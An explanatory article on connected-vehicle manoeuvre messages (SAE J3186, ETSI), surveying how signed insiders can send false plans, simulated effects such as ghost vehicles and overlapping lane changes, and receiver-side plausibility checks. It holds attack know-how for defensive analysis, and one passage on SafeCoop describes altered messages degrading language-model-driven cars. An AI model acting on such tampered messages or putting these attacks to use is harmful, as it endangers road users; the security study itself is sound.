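# Checking shared manoeuvre plans against a vehicle's own planner

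## What do connected vehicles tell each other about their planned manoeuvres?

Connected vehicles are cars, trucks and buses that exchange short radio messages with each other and with roadside equipment. This is called vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication. The basic V2X message is the status message, a regular broadcast of the sender's position, speed and heading. European vehicles send it as a Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), and North American ones as a Basic Safety Message (BSM). Collective perception messages (CPMs) add a list of objects that the sender's sensors have detected, which can include vehicles without a radio.

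A vehicle uses the newer manoeuvre message to announce a planned manoeuvre, ask another vehicle for room, accept or refuse such a request, or cancel. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, abbreviates the message to MCM. SAE International, the engineering society behind the North American standards, uses MSCM.

On a motorway with three lanes in each direction, car A is in the right lane at 120 km/h, closing on a truck travelling at 80. Car B is in the middle lane, also at 120 and slightly behind A, where A would have to move to overtake. A can brake and wait behind the truck, or B can ease off and let A in.

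From status messages alone, B's software has A's position and speed and must guess the rest, for example by assuming that A will hold its present speed. In *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025) simulated a motorway on which vehicles negotiated lane changes like A's, using either constant-speed guesses or knowledge of each other's planned trajectories. Knowing the planned trajectories raised the share of negotiated lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% with 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, and from 41% to 79% with 25. Real gains would be smaller, because the simulated vehicles computed each other's trajectories with the same models that moved the traffic. The simulation also included no vehicles that misreported their plans.

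### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2021) sorts cooperation between vehicles into four classes, and ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) adopts them.

In status-sharing, A broadcasts where it is and how fast it is going, and B draws its own conclusions.

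In intent-sharing, A also sends what it is about to do. A turn signal does this too, but a message can be far more exact. Wang, Avedisov and colleagues, in *Evaluating Intent Sharing Communication using Real Connected Vehicles*, give a motorway example: for the next five seconds the sender will stay in its lane, keep its speed between 22 and 25 m/s, and accelerate or brake by at most 1 m/s². They sent such messages from a moving car to a parked one on two Michigan highways. A plan expressed as limits on speed and acceleration fitted into 51 bytes. The same plan written as a list of road segments with times took at least 431 bytes, and the bigger messages were lost more often as the distance grew. Senders therefore have a reason to keep plans coarse, which leaves a receiver less to check because many different motions fit a coarse plan.

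In agreement-seeking, A asks B for a gap, and B may accept or refuse. ETSI also lets B offer a gap without being asked, and lets a roadside station propose a manoeuvre to several vehicles at once, for instance to spread them over the gates of a toll plaza.

The prescriptive class is for senders with authority, such as a police car intercepting a vehicle, a rescue service that needs a corridor, or a winter maintenance crew. These senders need special permission from the relevant authority, but ETSI still leaves each vehicle responsible for accepting or rejecting what it receives.

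### The J3186 exchange, step by step

SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (J3186, 2023) defines a protocol for vehicles to seek agreement on a manoeuvre. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (2022), by Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, security researchers at the chip maker Qualcomm, describes the protocol's steps based on a 2022 text of the standard. SAE calls the initiator, here A, the host vehicle, and B a remote vehicle.

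A first sends a request describing what each participant would do. Here, B would slow down and A would move into the gap. A can send the request to B alone, shape the radio beam to reach some of the nearby vehicles, or broadcast to everyone within range.

Each participant then answers yes or no, and a single refusal ends the negotiation. Suppose A's request also includes a car C in the left lane, which could move into the same gap from the other side. If C refuses, the manoeuvre does not go ahead, even though B has agreed.

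The manoeuvre starts once every participant has agreed to it. Any participant may still cancel it while it is under way, for example because of a flat tyre. It is complete once every participant has reported finishing its part.

Ambulances, police cars and other special vehicles follow a separate protocol without negotiation. If A were an ambulance, it would send B the manoeuvre without asking B to agree, so attackers have a reason to steal the right to send as a special vehicle.

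*When Cooperation Should End* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2026) simulates the exchange along SAE's lines. A repeats its request every 100 milliseconds for at most one second. If B accepts, A confirms, and B brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed of about 113 km/h. Five seconds after it began to brake, B is nine metres further back than it would otherwise have been. A changes lanes only when the gap is big enough and the move is safe. If A has not changed lanes within three seconds of the planned finish, both cars abandon the manoeuvre. The process takes up to eight seconds from the first request to the last chance to change lanes.

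J3186 describes cancellation only in outline and leaves implementers to decide when and how a vehicle cancels. Under the rule Molina-Masegosa and colleagues chose, A cancels as soon as it no longer has a reason to change lanes, for example because the truck has sped up. B then abandons its braking and must send a new message within 100 milliseconds to confirm that it received the cancellation. The rule halved the average duration of failed coordinations.

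Manoeuvre coordination often fails. In an earlier simulation, reported in *Towards effective V2X maneuver coordinations*, Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues found that 62% of attempts succeeded at 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane. At 25 vehicles, only 27% succeeded, and 48% failed after both cars had agreed, mostly because traffic developed differently from the plan and the host vehicle could not change lanes in time. In dense traffic, it is therefore normal for a vehicle to request a lane change and never make it.

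ETSI's study and Monteuuis et al. together describe the main fields of a J3186 message. Some fields appear only at certain stages. For example, a response contains an answer but no description of the manoeuvre.

| Field | Content | In the lane change |
|---|---|---|
| Destination IDs | Identifiers of all vehicles in the negotiation, including any that need not move | B and C |
| Maneuver ID | Number of the negotiation, since a vehicle can be in several at once | The same number in A's request and B's answer |
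| Sub-manoeuvre | One vehicle's part, with the identifiers of that vehicle and of those it affects, and its current state | One for B (slow down), one for A (move over) |
| Target road resource | The piece of road that the moving vehicle will occupy | The gap ahead of B |
| Times and motion | Start and end of the sub-manoeuvre, and data such as speed | The seconds in which A crosses into the middle lane |
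| Reason code | The answer to a request | B's yes or no |
| Execution status | Cancelled or completed | A's report that it has arrived |

J3186 allows a request to describe the target road resource as a box at a fixed position on the road, a box defined by one or two vehicles next to it ("the space ahead of B"), or a trajectory. A receiver judging the request can look up a fixed box on its own map, but for a box defined by neighbouring vehicles it must first find those vehicles.

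### Broadcasting plans all the time

In another family of designs, which goes back to a 2018 proposal by Lehmann and colleagues, every vehicle continuously broadcasts its planned trajectory, the one it is going to drive. If another vehicle with the right of way blocks a better trajectory, the blocked vehicle also broadcasts that one as its desired trajectory. Vehicles therefore need no separate request and response. ETSI calls these the reference trajectory and the requested trajectory.

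Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues describe a lane change of this kind in a 2023 article on message rates. A's planned trajectory has it slowing down behind the truck. Its desired trajectory runs through the middle lane and collides with B's plan, so A broadcasts both. If B is willing to help, its planner works out a slower trajectory, which B broadcasts as its new plan. A then finds no collision and makes its desired trajectory its planned one. If B's plan doesn't change, A treats that as a no. Neither vehicle sends an explicit yes or no, although ETSI describes an extension in which vehicles do.

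ETSI's version adds an alternative trajectory, which a vehicle uses to offer help before anyone asks, and attaches a cost to every trajectory. Costs run from −1, the best a vehicle could do if all others gave way, to +1, the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. There is no standard formula, so each manufacturer computes costs in its own way. B therefore cannot recompute A's cost and can only accept or reject it.

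Broadcasting plans uses up radio capacity. In the 2023 simulations, a message carrying a ten-second trajectory of 30 points took 329 bytes, and one carrying both planned and desired trajectories took 608. The article therefore proposes that a vehicle send a new plan only when there is a reason to. Under one of its two rules, the vehicle sends a message when its plan has shifted by more than 1.5 metres from the last one broadcast, which includes every lane change, or when a maximum interval has passed. The joint format in ETSI's study covers a longer period, about 30 seconds, and describes a trajectory as distance along a lane and offset from its centre line. Small position errors have little effect on this description, but the receiver must first match the sender's lanes to those on its own map.

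The continuous design is clearly better for checking plans, because by the time A asks for the gap, B has already received a series of A's plans and seen whether A kept to them. J3186 makes intent-sharing optional, so B can receive a request from a car that has sent only status messages so far.

### Where the messages enter the planning stack

The planning stack is the chain of software that turns sensor data and maps into driving decisions. B's perception software combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner) into a list of objects: a car ahead to the right and a truck beyond it. The map adds the lanes and where they lead. B uses the objects and the map to forecast where the other vehicles will be over the next few seconds. The planner then chooses B's own trajectory to stay clear of everything in the forecast.

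V2X messages enter this chain at several points. Status and collective perception messages add to the vehicle's information about where things are now. A planned trajectory goes into the forecast, and ETSI notes that it can replace the receiver's own prediction of the sender's movement. A request goes to the planner. According to ETSI, B's software checks whether the requested trajectory collides with B's own, looks for trajectories that would avoid the collision, and calculates their cost. It then either adopts one and accepts the request, or keeps its plan and declines.

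A's software does similar calculations before it sends anything. In simulations by Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, including their 2026 study, a car requests a lane change only if the forecast shows that it would benefit, that it cannot change lanes alone, and that neither car would have to brake harder than 3 m/s². Ordinary operation therefore already produces most of what a planner check would need, namely a forecast for the sender and a judgement of whether the manoeuvre is possible.

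Molina-Masegosa and colleagues describe a loop in which a vehicle uses the plans it receives to improve its forecast, uses that forecast to shape its own plan, and sends the plan to other vehicles in its next message. This helps coordination, but once vehicle B has used vehicle A's plan in its forecast, the forecast will naturally agree with that plan, whether or not the plan is true. To make a meaningful comparison, B needs a forecast computed without A's message.

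### What a signature proves

Under IEEE 1609.2, the security standard that J3186 relies on, A digitally signs each V2X message with a secret key and attaches a certificate containing the matching public key. B can use the public key to verify that nobody has altered the message since A signed it and that the signer holds a valid certificate.

If A always used the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers along the road could follow it from home to work. Vehicles therefore use pseudonym certificates, which do not reveal the owner, and change them along with the identifier in their messages. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; ITS communications security architecture and security management* (2021) describes the authorities that support this system in Europe. An enrolment authority admits the vehicle to the system, an authorisation authority issues the certificates the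 vehicle signs with, and a misbehaviour authority handles reports about senders of false information.

Identifier changes can disrupt a cooperative manoeuvre. If A switches its identifier between the request and the lane change, B may no longer recognise its partner. ETSI suggests that vehicles could keep their identifier for a limited time while they cooperate, and leaves the details to later work. After a switch, B also can't link A to any record it had of A's earlier conduct.

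A valid signature does not show that the plan is true. Monteuuis and colleagues distinguish external attackers, who cannot sign messages properly, from internal attackers, who are authenticated members of the network. Signatures stop only the external ones. An internal attacker can put any value into any field of a manoeuvre message and sign it, and the receiver's verification will succeed. Monteuuis and colleagues also consider an attack in which a single sender uses several pseudonyms to send both the request and the responses, faking a negotiation between cars that do not exist. They point out that the receiver cannot corroborate such a message without another source of data, such as its own camera.

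A plan can be false even when no attacker is involved and the message's signature is valid. ETSI warns that if a vehicle's estimate of its own position is off by enough, its message will place it in a different lane from the one it is planning for.

Plans are also harder to check than status messages. B can detect a false position from A immediately by radar, but if A announces that it will be in the middle lane in four seconds, B has nothing to measure yet. B can either compare the announcement with a forecast or wait and see, by which time it will already have braked. ETSI's study requires receivers to be able to check manoeuvre data for consistency, integrity and plausibility, accept or reject it accordingly, and detect and report misbehaviour. It mentions that the overlap between sensors, radio and digital map can reveal inconsistencies, but does not explain how a vehicle should look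 for them.

### Where the standards stand

J3186 is the only one of these documents that a manufacturer could build to today. SAE International issued the 59-page first edition on 23 March 2023, and it covers only communication between vehicles. ETSI has been working on its manoeuvre service for longer. Correa, Alms and colleagues described it as in progress in 2019, in *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*. ETSI published its study, TR 103 578, in April 2024, but this is a technical report that prepares for a standard. It collects message formats from French, German and European research projects and offers a joint proposal as a starting point.

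The binding European text is to be a technical specification, TS 103 561, which has probably not been published yet. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues cited a January 2025 draft, version 0.0.9, in 2025 and again in a June 2026 paper. Meanwhile, some European vehicles may begin to share plans through the CAM, since ETSI has decided that its second release can optionally include the sender's future trajectory, about once a second.

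Europe does not yet have a final message for a planner check to read. Designers could not simply copy a check written for J3186, because J3186 lets a sender describe its target as a box on the road, while ETSI's study has only trajectories. ETSI says it will take up these differences in the specification and in talks with SAE on harmonising it with J3186.

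## What can a false manoeuvre message make other vehicles do?

A false manoeuvre message causes harm when other vehicles act on it. B may brake to open a gap for a car that never comes, A may move into a gap that another car is also heading for, and either may give up a lane change it could have made. The evidence on these effects is one threat assessment done on paper and a handful of simulations, several of which tested false status messages instead of false plans.

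### The threat assessment of J3186

Monteuuis and colleagues described 16 attacks that an insider, an attacker with a valid certificate, could carry out with J3186 messages. They rated each attack as high, medium or low on three criteria. Reproducibility is high if the attack is easy to repeat and low if complexity or cost makes it hard to repeat. Impact is high for catastrophic damage such as an accident, medium for moderate damage such as a traffic jam, and low for minor harm. Stealthiness is low if a receiver can detect the attacker from the broadcast information alone, and medium if it needs several detectors, message types or data sources to notice the attack. The overall risk is the rating that at least two criteria share, or medium if all three differ.

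Eight attacks came out as high risk, one as medium and seven as low. The table sorts them by what the attacker would gain.

| Aim | False content | Effect on other vehicles | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Sub-manoeuvres that overlap in place and time | Two cars head for the same spot | High |
| Collision | Maximum speed far above the limit (200 km/h where 130 applies) | Participants drive too fast | High |
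| Collision | Minimum speed far below the limit (10 km/h) | Participants drive dangerously slowly | High |
| Collision | Target in a lane that does not exist | A car leaves the road | Medium |
| Blocking | Request and answers from one sender posing as several cars | Others keep clear of an invented manoeuvre | High |
| Blocking | Refusal of every request | Negotiations fail | High |
| Blocking | No answer to requests | Negotiations stall | High |
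| Blocking | Manoeuvre that lasts longer than a minute | Others cannot start theirs | High |
| Blocking | Vehicle wider than its lane | Others hold back | Low |
| Blocking | Vehicle longer than 30 metres | Others hold back | Low |
| Blocking | Plausible but wrong vehicle width | Others hold back at a chosen moment | Low |
| Computation | Many invented participants and sub-manoeuvres | Long processing time | High |
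| Computation | Start time after the end time | Wasted processing | Low |
| Computation | Start time before the message's own timestamp | Wasted processing | Low |
| Computation | Missing mandatory field | Undecodable message, occupied channel | Low |
| Computation | Target description that does not match its declared type | Undecodable message, occupied channel | Low |

The ratings are at best a rough ranking. Fifteen of the 16 attacks have high reproducibility because they need no special hardware, so any of these that also has a high impact is rated high risk, however easy it is to detect. The request to drive at 200 km/h is rated high risk, although any car with speed limits in its map can reject it. Five of the eight high-risk attacks have the lowest rating for stealthiness, often because the signature exposes the attacker's certificate, which somebody will eventually report and an authority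 will revoke. Revocation comes too late to protect the first car that swerves in response to the message.

The impact ratings are even less reliable. Overlapping sub-manoeuvres can end in a crash, but their rating is explained by the receiver being unable to decode the message, an explanation that appears to be copied from the entry for malformed messages. Constant refusals are rated high because they make traffic inefficient, while an exaggerated width is rated low because it causes a traffic jam, although a traffic jam should count as medium on the stated scale. A plausible but wrong width has one rating of each kind, so the majority rule would make it medium, but the table lists it as low. That width is also one of the few false values on the list that a receiver could not dismiss immediately.

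### Sending two cars to the same spot

An attacker can propose overlapping manoeuvres in a single request or in separate negotiations. If both manoeuvres are in one request, each recipient can compare them and see the conflict. Monteuuis and colleagues also describe an attacker who negotiates with each car separately. On the motorway from the earlier example, the attacker would invite A to move from the right lane into the gap ahead of B, and invite C to move from the left lane into the same gap at the same time.

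Each request looks safe on its own. A's planner finds the gap free because C is still in the left lane, and C's planner also finds it free. The cars will detect the conflict only when both start to move, and whether they collide then depends on how much their planners still rely on their own sensors.

*Beyond the Dolev-Yao Model* (2016), an analysis of attackers on several V2X applications, also separates nuisance from danger by whether the car has a non-cooperative fallback. If it does, a false message can do little more than force the car to use it. Cooperative cruise control, for example, should be able to revert to ordinary adaptive cruise control, which keeps its distance by radar. In a cooperative overtaking manoeuvre without a fallback, a false message becomes a safety problem.

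### False data during a lane change

*Vulnerability Analysis of Vehicular Coordinated Maneuvers* (Kalogiannis, Henriksson and Papadimitratos, 2023) simulates what happens when a car sends false manoeuvre messages. One or two cars in the right lane have to coordinate a manoeuvre with a row of faster cars in the left lane, and the cars broadcast manoeuvre messages five times a second. The right lane moves at 12.5 or 25 m/s and the left lane at 16.5 to 41 m/s, with spacings of 10 to 50 metres.

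In some runs, the attacker was an insider, a car in the left lane that misstated its speed, its acceleration, or its position by 10 to 100 metres. In others, an outsider jammed the manoeuvring car's radio, blocking some or all messages. The researchers ran each attack against cars that relied on messages alone and against cars that also used their own sensors. The table gives the share of cases with a safety violation.

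| Attack | One car, messages only | One car, with sensors | Two cars, messages only | Two cars, with sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False position | 74% | 17% | 90% | 26% |
| False speed | 78% | 31% | 86% | 48% |
| False acceleration | 47% | 25% | 92% | 44% |
| Jamming | 85% | 48% | 96% | 74% |
| Stealth jamming | 69% | 34% | 86% | 53% |
| Total | 74% | 28% | 84% | 43% |

The 84% total for two cars with no sensors can't be a plain average, because every attack caused violations in at least 86% of cases. Either the researchers' slides contain a misprint, or the total includes runs outside the five categories. The slides also don't define "safety violation" or give a rate for runs without an attack. The percentages apply to the settings the researchers chose and are weak evidence of how often a false message would cause trouble in ordinary traffic.

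Sensors helped most against a false position, which radar can directly disprove, and less against false speeds. They helped little against jamming when two cars were manoeuvring, probably in part because the simulated sensors reached 250 metres ahead but only 30 metres behind. At the greatest difference in speed between the lanes, 20 m/s, a car coming up from behind would cross those 30 metres in 1.5 seconds. The slides also chart how hard the cars hit each other with the lanes at 25 and 41 m/s. Twelve attack settings appear in the chart without sensors, but only two appear with them, both false speeds.

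This is the most direct evidence on falsified manoeuvre messages, but the attacker lied about its position and motion rather than promising a manoeuvre and then doing something else. *Impacts of misbehavior in Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS)*, a thesis that tests the same kind of coordination against the same kinds of attack, finds that attacks with similar effects on traffic can put the attacker at very different levels of risk. An attacker that wants to avoid crashing can therefore choose an attack that is safer for itself.

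Shared plans can also make cars more robust against interference. *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing* (2026) reports tests that coupled a real vehicle to a simulation and simulated an attack that delayed messages between cars. Cars that shared only their status crashed often, while those that shared their intentions avoided collisions in all 13 scenarios, because a plan that arrives late still describes the seconds ahead.

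A receiving vehicle's sensors help only if it links what they measure to the right sender. In *Application level attacks on Connected Vehicle Protocols*, Abdo, Malek and colleagues simulated insiders who abused a protocol for platoons, which are strings of cars that drive close together under one leader. Two platoons merge through a request, an acceptance and a completion message, much as in J3186. In one attack, a car between two distant platoons posed as the last member of the front one. The leader of the rear platoon checked with its ranging sensor, found a car ahead, and accelerated the whole platoon to its maximum speed to close a gap that was far too large. The sensor had measured a real car, but the platoon's software attached the wrong identity to it. Other simulated attacks caused crashes and delayed emergency vehicles.

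### An agreement that the driver knows nothing about

False messages can also come from a car without its driver's knowledge. *A Non-Invasive Cyberrisk in Cooperative Driving*, by Bapp, Becker and colleagues in Karlsruhe and Hanover, considers a human-driven car that carries an attacker's transmitter, such as an infected smartphone. The transmitter presents the car as automated and agrees to manoeuvres on its behalf. The attacker needs a valid certificate, which authorities would revoke soon after the first crash, so Bapp and colleagues expect such an attack to strike many cars at once.

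In one simulation, a pickup loses its load in front of an automated car while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Without cooperation, the automated car's safest choice is to brake in its lane, perhaps hitting the load at low speed. But a false message makes it appear that the oncoming car has agreed to move aside, so the automated car swerves into its path. The oncoming driver notices only when the automated car begins to swerve.

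A collision was unavoidable if that driver took longer than about 0.7 seconds to react. In the experiments that Bapp and colleagues cite, drivers who expected to brake took roughly 0.5 to 1.1 seconds, and drivers surprised by another car took 0.96 to 1.28 seconds. Nearly every surprised driver would react too late. For one severe crash, Bapp and colleagues estimate an 86% risk of serious injury to at least one occupant and a 44% risk of death in the oncoming car, though they call these figures rough.

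They also had people drive behind an automated car in a virtual-reality simulator as it steered around a broken-down truck. The automated car would normally warn a human driver behind it, for example with its hazard lights, but it gave no warning because it had received false messages confirming that the car behind knew about the truck. The participants coped in clear daylight but had accidents or near-accidents in rain with a low sun.

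A planner check would find little to object to in the oncoming car's agreement. The car could physically perform the manoeuvre, and until the agreed moment a cooperating car and an unwitting driver behave alike. Bapp and colleagues therefore propose a second channel, in which cars confirm the plan with their headlights:

1. The automated car flashes a random code with its lights, too fast for the human eye. The other car must read the code with its camera and return it by radio, which shows that it can receive light signals.
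2. The cars negotiate the manoeuvre by radio. From the agreed roles and some random numbers, each computes the light sequence that every participant should send.
3. During the manoeuvre, each car flashes its own sequence and checks the others'. If a sequence is wrong, the observing car ends the cooperation, warns the others and predicts the partner's movement as it would for any non-cooperating car.

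The camera also shows which car the light comes from, which a radio message does not. Each correct bit halves the chance that a car without the plan could have guessed the sequence. At 20 bits per second, that chance would be 1 in 1,700 by the time the automated car enters the opposite lane and 1 in a million by the point of no return. The prototype transmitted a pattern from a parked car to one approaching at 20 km/h. In the example that Bapp and colleagues show, one bit was wrong.

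The method needs a clear line of sight for long enough before the dangerous part begins. It also proves only that the other car's control system has the plan, so a compromised automated car could flash the correct sequence and then not follow the plan.

### Blocking the road

An attacker can hold up traffic more simply by refusing every request, since a single car can stop every manoeuvre that needs its consent. Not replying has the same effect, and Monteuuis and colleagues give it the top rating for stealthiness. Because honest cars also refuse requests, a receiver can recognise constant refusal only by watching the same sender over many requests, which becomes impossible when the sender changes its certificate.

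Ghost manoeuvres and overlong reservations keep a stretch of road empty for a manoeuvre that no vehicle will perform. The closest measurements come from cooperative ramp merging, where a roadside station collects status messages from cars on the motorway and the ramp, sets their merging order, and sends each car instructions on how to drive or which cars to watch.

In *Evaluating Cybersecurity Risks of Cooperative Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic Environments*, Zhao, Abdo and colleagues (2022) simulated 39 combinations of traffic density, share of connected cars and share of cars with falsified data. The attacker made cars appear to stop suddenly or slow down gradually, so the station slowed the cars behind them. In the worst case, when traffic was dense, all cars were connected and half had falsified data, the average speed fell by 55%, from 39 to 18 km/h.

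In light traffic with half of the cars connected, cooperative merging raised the average speed from 38 to 43 km/h. The two attacks lowered it to 30 and 29 km/h, both slower than with no cooperation. A defence that compares claimed positions with radio signal strength brought the speed back to 42 and 40 km/h.

Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker alters other cars' messages on the way to the station but cannot forge signatures. A station that verified signatures would reject the altered messages, so the results apply to insiders who lie about themselves. An attacker would need many such insiders to falsify the data of half the connected cars.

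In *Evaluations of Cyberattacks on Cooperative Control of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues simulated merging roads, intersections and roundabouts where a roadside unit lets cars through in order of arrival. At an intersection, a single abnormally slow ghost vehicle caused queues on the road where it supposedly was and on the other roads, because cars from all directions wait in the same sequence.

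On the merging road, a simulated ghost accelerated and passed the car ahead of it within the lane, which no real car could do. The real car behind followed the ghost and hit the car the ghost had passed. These results assume that cars learn about each other from the roadside unit and that the radio link has no delays or losses. Ordinary radar distance control would probably have prevented the collision, but it would have done less about the queue at the intersection, where cars wait for vehicles on other roads that their radar may not reach.

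False plans had a similar effect in a simulation of cars driven by language models. In *SafeCoop* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025), groups of four cars described the scene, nearby objects and their own intentions to one another in plain language, across 32 difficult traffic situations. The score rewards completing the route and penalises infractions. Cooperating cars scored 55.9, and cars without communication scored 34.7. When an attacker altered the messages, the score dropped to 30.3, again below that of cars that did not cooperate.

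Most of this loss came from cars completing less of their routes, 43% instead of 72%. The measure for collisions between vehicles hardly changed, from 0.51 to 0.55. The attacker changed positions and object lists as well as intentions, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of a false plan.

### Wasting the receiver's computing time

Some attacks on the list target the receiving computer. Malformed messages and impossible times take little processing, since software can discard them early. A request full of invented participants is worse, because each one looks like a vehicle that the receiver must find, follow and plan around. Monteuuis and colleagues rate this attack as high risk, but they did not measure how long a receiver would take to process such a request.

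A planner check adds to the problem because, if B runs its planner for every request it receives, an attacker can make B do a great deal of computation with one short message. B would have to reject obviously nonsensical requests first and limit how many requests from one sender reach the planner. An attacker with several certificates could still get around that limit.

### Reactions that spread to honest cars

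*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (Gaber, Wahid and colleagues, 2026), the newest simulation study, models how cars react to false messages. It includes 76 attacks on status and hazard messages, but no manoeuvre messages. Of the 1,870 simulated vehicles, 374 sent false data and 150 others let received messages control their speed.

False speed data had the clearest effect, with 105 collisions compared with 66 without attacks. In one case, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 m/s, and the car behind it accelerated and hit it at 6.6 m/s. Other groups of attacks changed the total by −6 to +10 collisions, which may well be chance, because Gaber and colleagues ran a single traffic scenario with fixed random seeds. They also switched off the simulator's own safe-speed check whenever a message controlled a car, so the simulated cars could not fall back on it to ignore a false speed. Real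 cars with working radar should do better.

Gaber and colleagues also traced how a false message indirectly affected another car. A stationary attacker reported that it was accelerating, and the first car behind it began to move. That car then truthfully broadcast its own movement, and a second car began to move in response.

A false manoeuvre request could spread in the same way. If B brakes for a ghost vehicle, the driver behind B has to brake too, and B's messages about its braking are true. A car further back that looks for evidence of the ghost's lane change would see B making room for it.

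## Which false messages can be caught without consulting the planner?

A receiving vehicle can catch many of the false messages described so far with simpler tools than its planner, such as a clock, a map, a camera or a record of the sender's recent messages. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026) sorts these checks, which it calls detectors, into five classes by what the vehicle compares the message with. Manufacturers choose their own detectors and decide how the vehicle reacts. The standard specifies only the report a vehicle sends to the misbehaviour authority, including the evidence each class of detector must supply.

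An annex lists 36 example checks on the CAM, the European status message.

| The vehicle compares the message with | Evidence in the report | Examples for the CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | The message | 6 |
| Earlier messages of the same type from the same sender | Two or more messages | 14 |
| The map and other knowledge of the surroundings | The message and, where required, the map data | 6 |
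| Onboard sensors | The message and, where required, the sensor readings | 8 |
| Other message types or other senders | Two or more messages | 1 |

The remaining example, a comparison of the claimed speed with a Doppler measurement, has no class in ETSI's list.

None of the 36 examples concerns a planned manoeuvre. Most checks on manoeuvre messages come from Monteuuis and colleagues, who suggested a defence against 15 of their 16 attacks on J3186. (The sixteenth is a message that lacks a mandatory field, so a receiver cannot decode it anyway.) They also assume that many checks on status messages, such as the one for an implausible speed, will carry over to manoeuvre messages. They did not measure how well any of these proposals works.

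### Implausible values

The simplest checks use only the message itself. In a J3186 request, the start time must come before the end time and after the message's own timestamp. The format of the target description must match its declared type. Monteuuis and colleagues also suggest limits, such as one minute for a whole manoeuvre and 30 metres for a vehicle's length. The length limit would wrongly reject an Australian road train, so the right limit depends on where the car is driving.

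Overlapping sub-manoeuvres take a little more work to detect. Suppose one car is to occupy its target from time s₁ to e₁ and another from s₂ to e₂. The two periods overlap if s₁ < e₂ and s₂ < e₁. If they do, the receiver must check whether the two targets share a piece of road, which is easy for boxes at fixed positions. But J3186 also allows boxes defined by neighbouring vehicles, and "the space ahead of B" may be the same gap as "the space behind D". To check that, the receiver has to locate B and D, and it can't do so from the message alone.

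An attacker can get around the overlap check by splitting the manoeuvres between two negotiations, as in the earlier example where A and C are invited into the same gap. Neither request then contains anything its recipient could object to.

### Conflict with earlier messages

More of ETSI's examples for the CAM fall into this class than into any other, because status messages arrive in a steady stream. A car's position should change by about as much as its reported speed implies, and its heading should turn at about the reported yaw rate. These checks work well against attackers who control only part of a message. *Misbehaviour Detection* (2022), a white paper from the connected-car industry association 5GAA, gives the example of a forged satellite signal. The signal falsifies every field that the victim's car derives from satellite positioning but leaves the others true, so the fields no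 longer agree. An insider with its own transmitter can falsify all the fields together.

This class of checks has less to compare in manoeuvre messages. Under J3186, a request may be the first manoeuvre message that B has ever received from A, and repeated requests have the same content. B can still compare the fields that should never change. If A's request gives its width as 2.6 metres and an earlier one gave 1.8, one of them is false. Monteuuis and colleagues propose this check against an attacker who exaggerates its width in a single message to hold others back at a chosen moment.

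They also propose treating a car as suspect if it declines every request within a short window, for example five seconds. That window seems too short, because a car hemmed in by dense traffic may have good reason to refuse several neighbours in a row. They suggest excluding a car that never answers from further negotiations and reporting it, with evidence that its radio was working at the time.

Where vehicles broadcast their plans continuously, a receiver can compare each plan with the previous one. A changed plan does not prove that a message is false, because honest plans change often. Under the message rule that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues proposed, a car sends a new plan because it has moved more than 1.5 metres from the old one. Only a physically impossible change would do so, such as a new plan that starts 20 metres from where the old one put the car a tenth of a second earlier.

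This class of checks misses any false value that stays the same. For example, a car that falsely reports a width of 2.6 metres in every manoeuvre message goes undetected because its messages agree with each other.

### Conflict with the known surroundings

The receiver can use its map to catch a request to move into a lane that does not exist. J3186 requests can give the target lane as an offset, which the receiver compares with the number of lanes on its map. On the three-lane motorway from the earlier example, a request for a fourth lane fails this check immediately. Roadworks complicate the check, since a temporary lane may be missing from the map and a closed lane may still be on it.

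B can also use the map to catch the request to drive at 200 km/h where the limit is 130, or it can use the signs its camera has read or the average speed of the surrounding traffic. But ambulances may lawfully exceed the limit, and Monteuuis and colleagues use them to illustrate how hard it is to design robust checks for manoeuvre messages. If B rejects every request above 130, it will ignore real ambulances. If it exempts every sender that claims to be an ambulance, attackers will make that claim too.

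ETSI's example checks on hazard warnings, a separate message type called the Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM), suggest what a receiver could require. A vehicle that announces itself as an approaching emergency vehicle should give its type as "special vehicle". Its status messages should give the same type and report that its light bar is on. However, an attacker fills in all these fields, so it can make them agree.

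The certificate is harder to get around. It lists the messages its holder may send and can grant privileges over particular fields, so a receiver could accept the higher speed only from senders with certificates issued for special vehicles. This check would stop an ordinary insider but not an attacker who has stolen an ambulance's radio unit. B would then need a camera to notice that no ambulance is coming.

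ETSI's description of the knowledge of the surroundings also includes the Local Dynamic Map, a database that stores V2X data alongside the vehicle's own position and speed. This weakens this class of checks against an attacker who sends many messages. If B has already stored a ghost vehicle from earlier status messages, a later request from that ghost will fit that knowledge well. A ghost that asks for a real lane at a legal speed also passes every check against the road map.

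### Conflict with onboard sensors

A camera can reveal an invented vehicle that a map check would miss. If the sender of a request reports being 40 metres ahead in the right lane, but B's camera has a clear view of that lane and shows it empty, the sender is not where it claims to be. Monteuuis and colleagues recommend this check against invented participants and against a single sender posing as both parties to a negotiation.

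Sensors are needed here because a carefully made ghost gives few other signs of being false. Ansari, Petit and colleagues include such ghosts in *VASP* (2023), their platform for simulating attacks on status messages. They note that an attacker can give a ghost its own certificate and plausible movement while the attacker's car continues to send true messages. They rate a ghost that suddenly appears right in front of its victim as easy to detect, since the victim soon finds no vehicle there. By then, the victim may have braked hard and been hit from behind.

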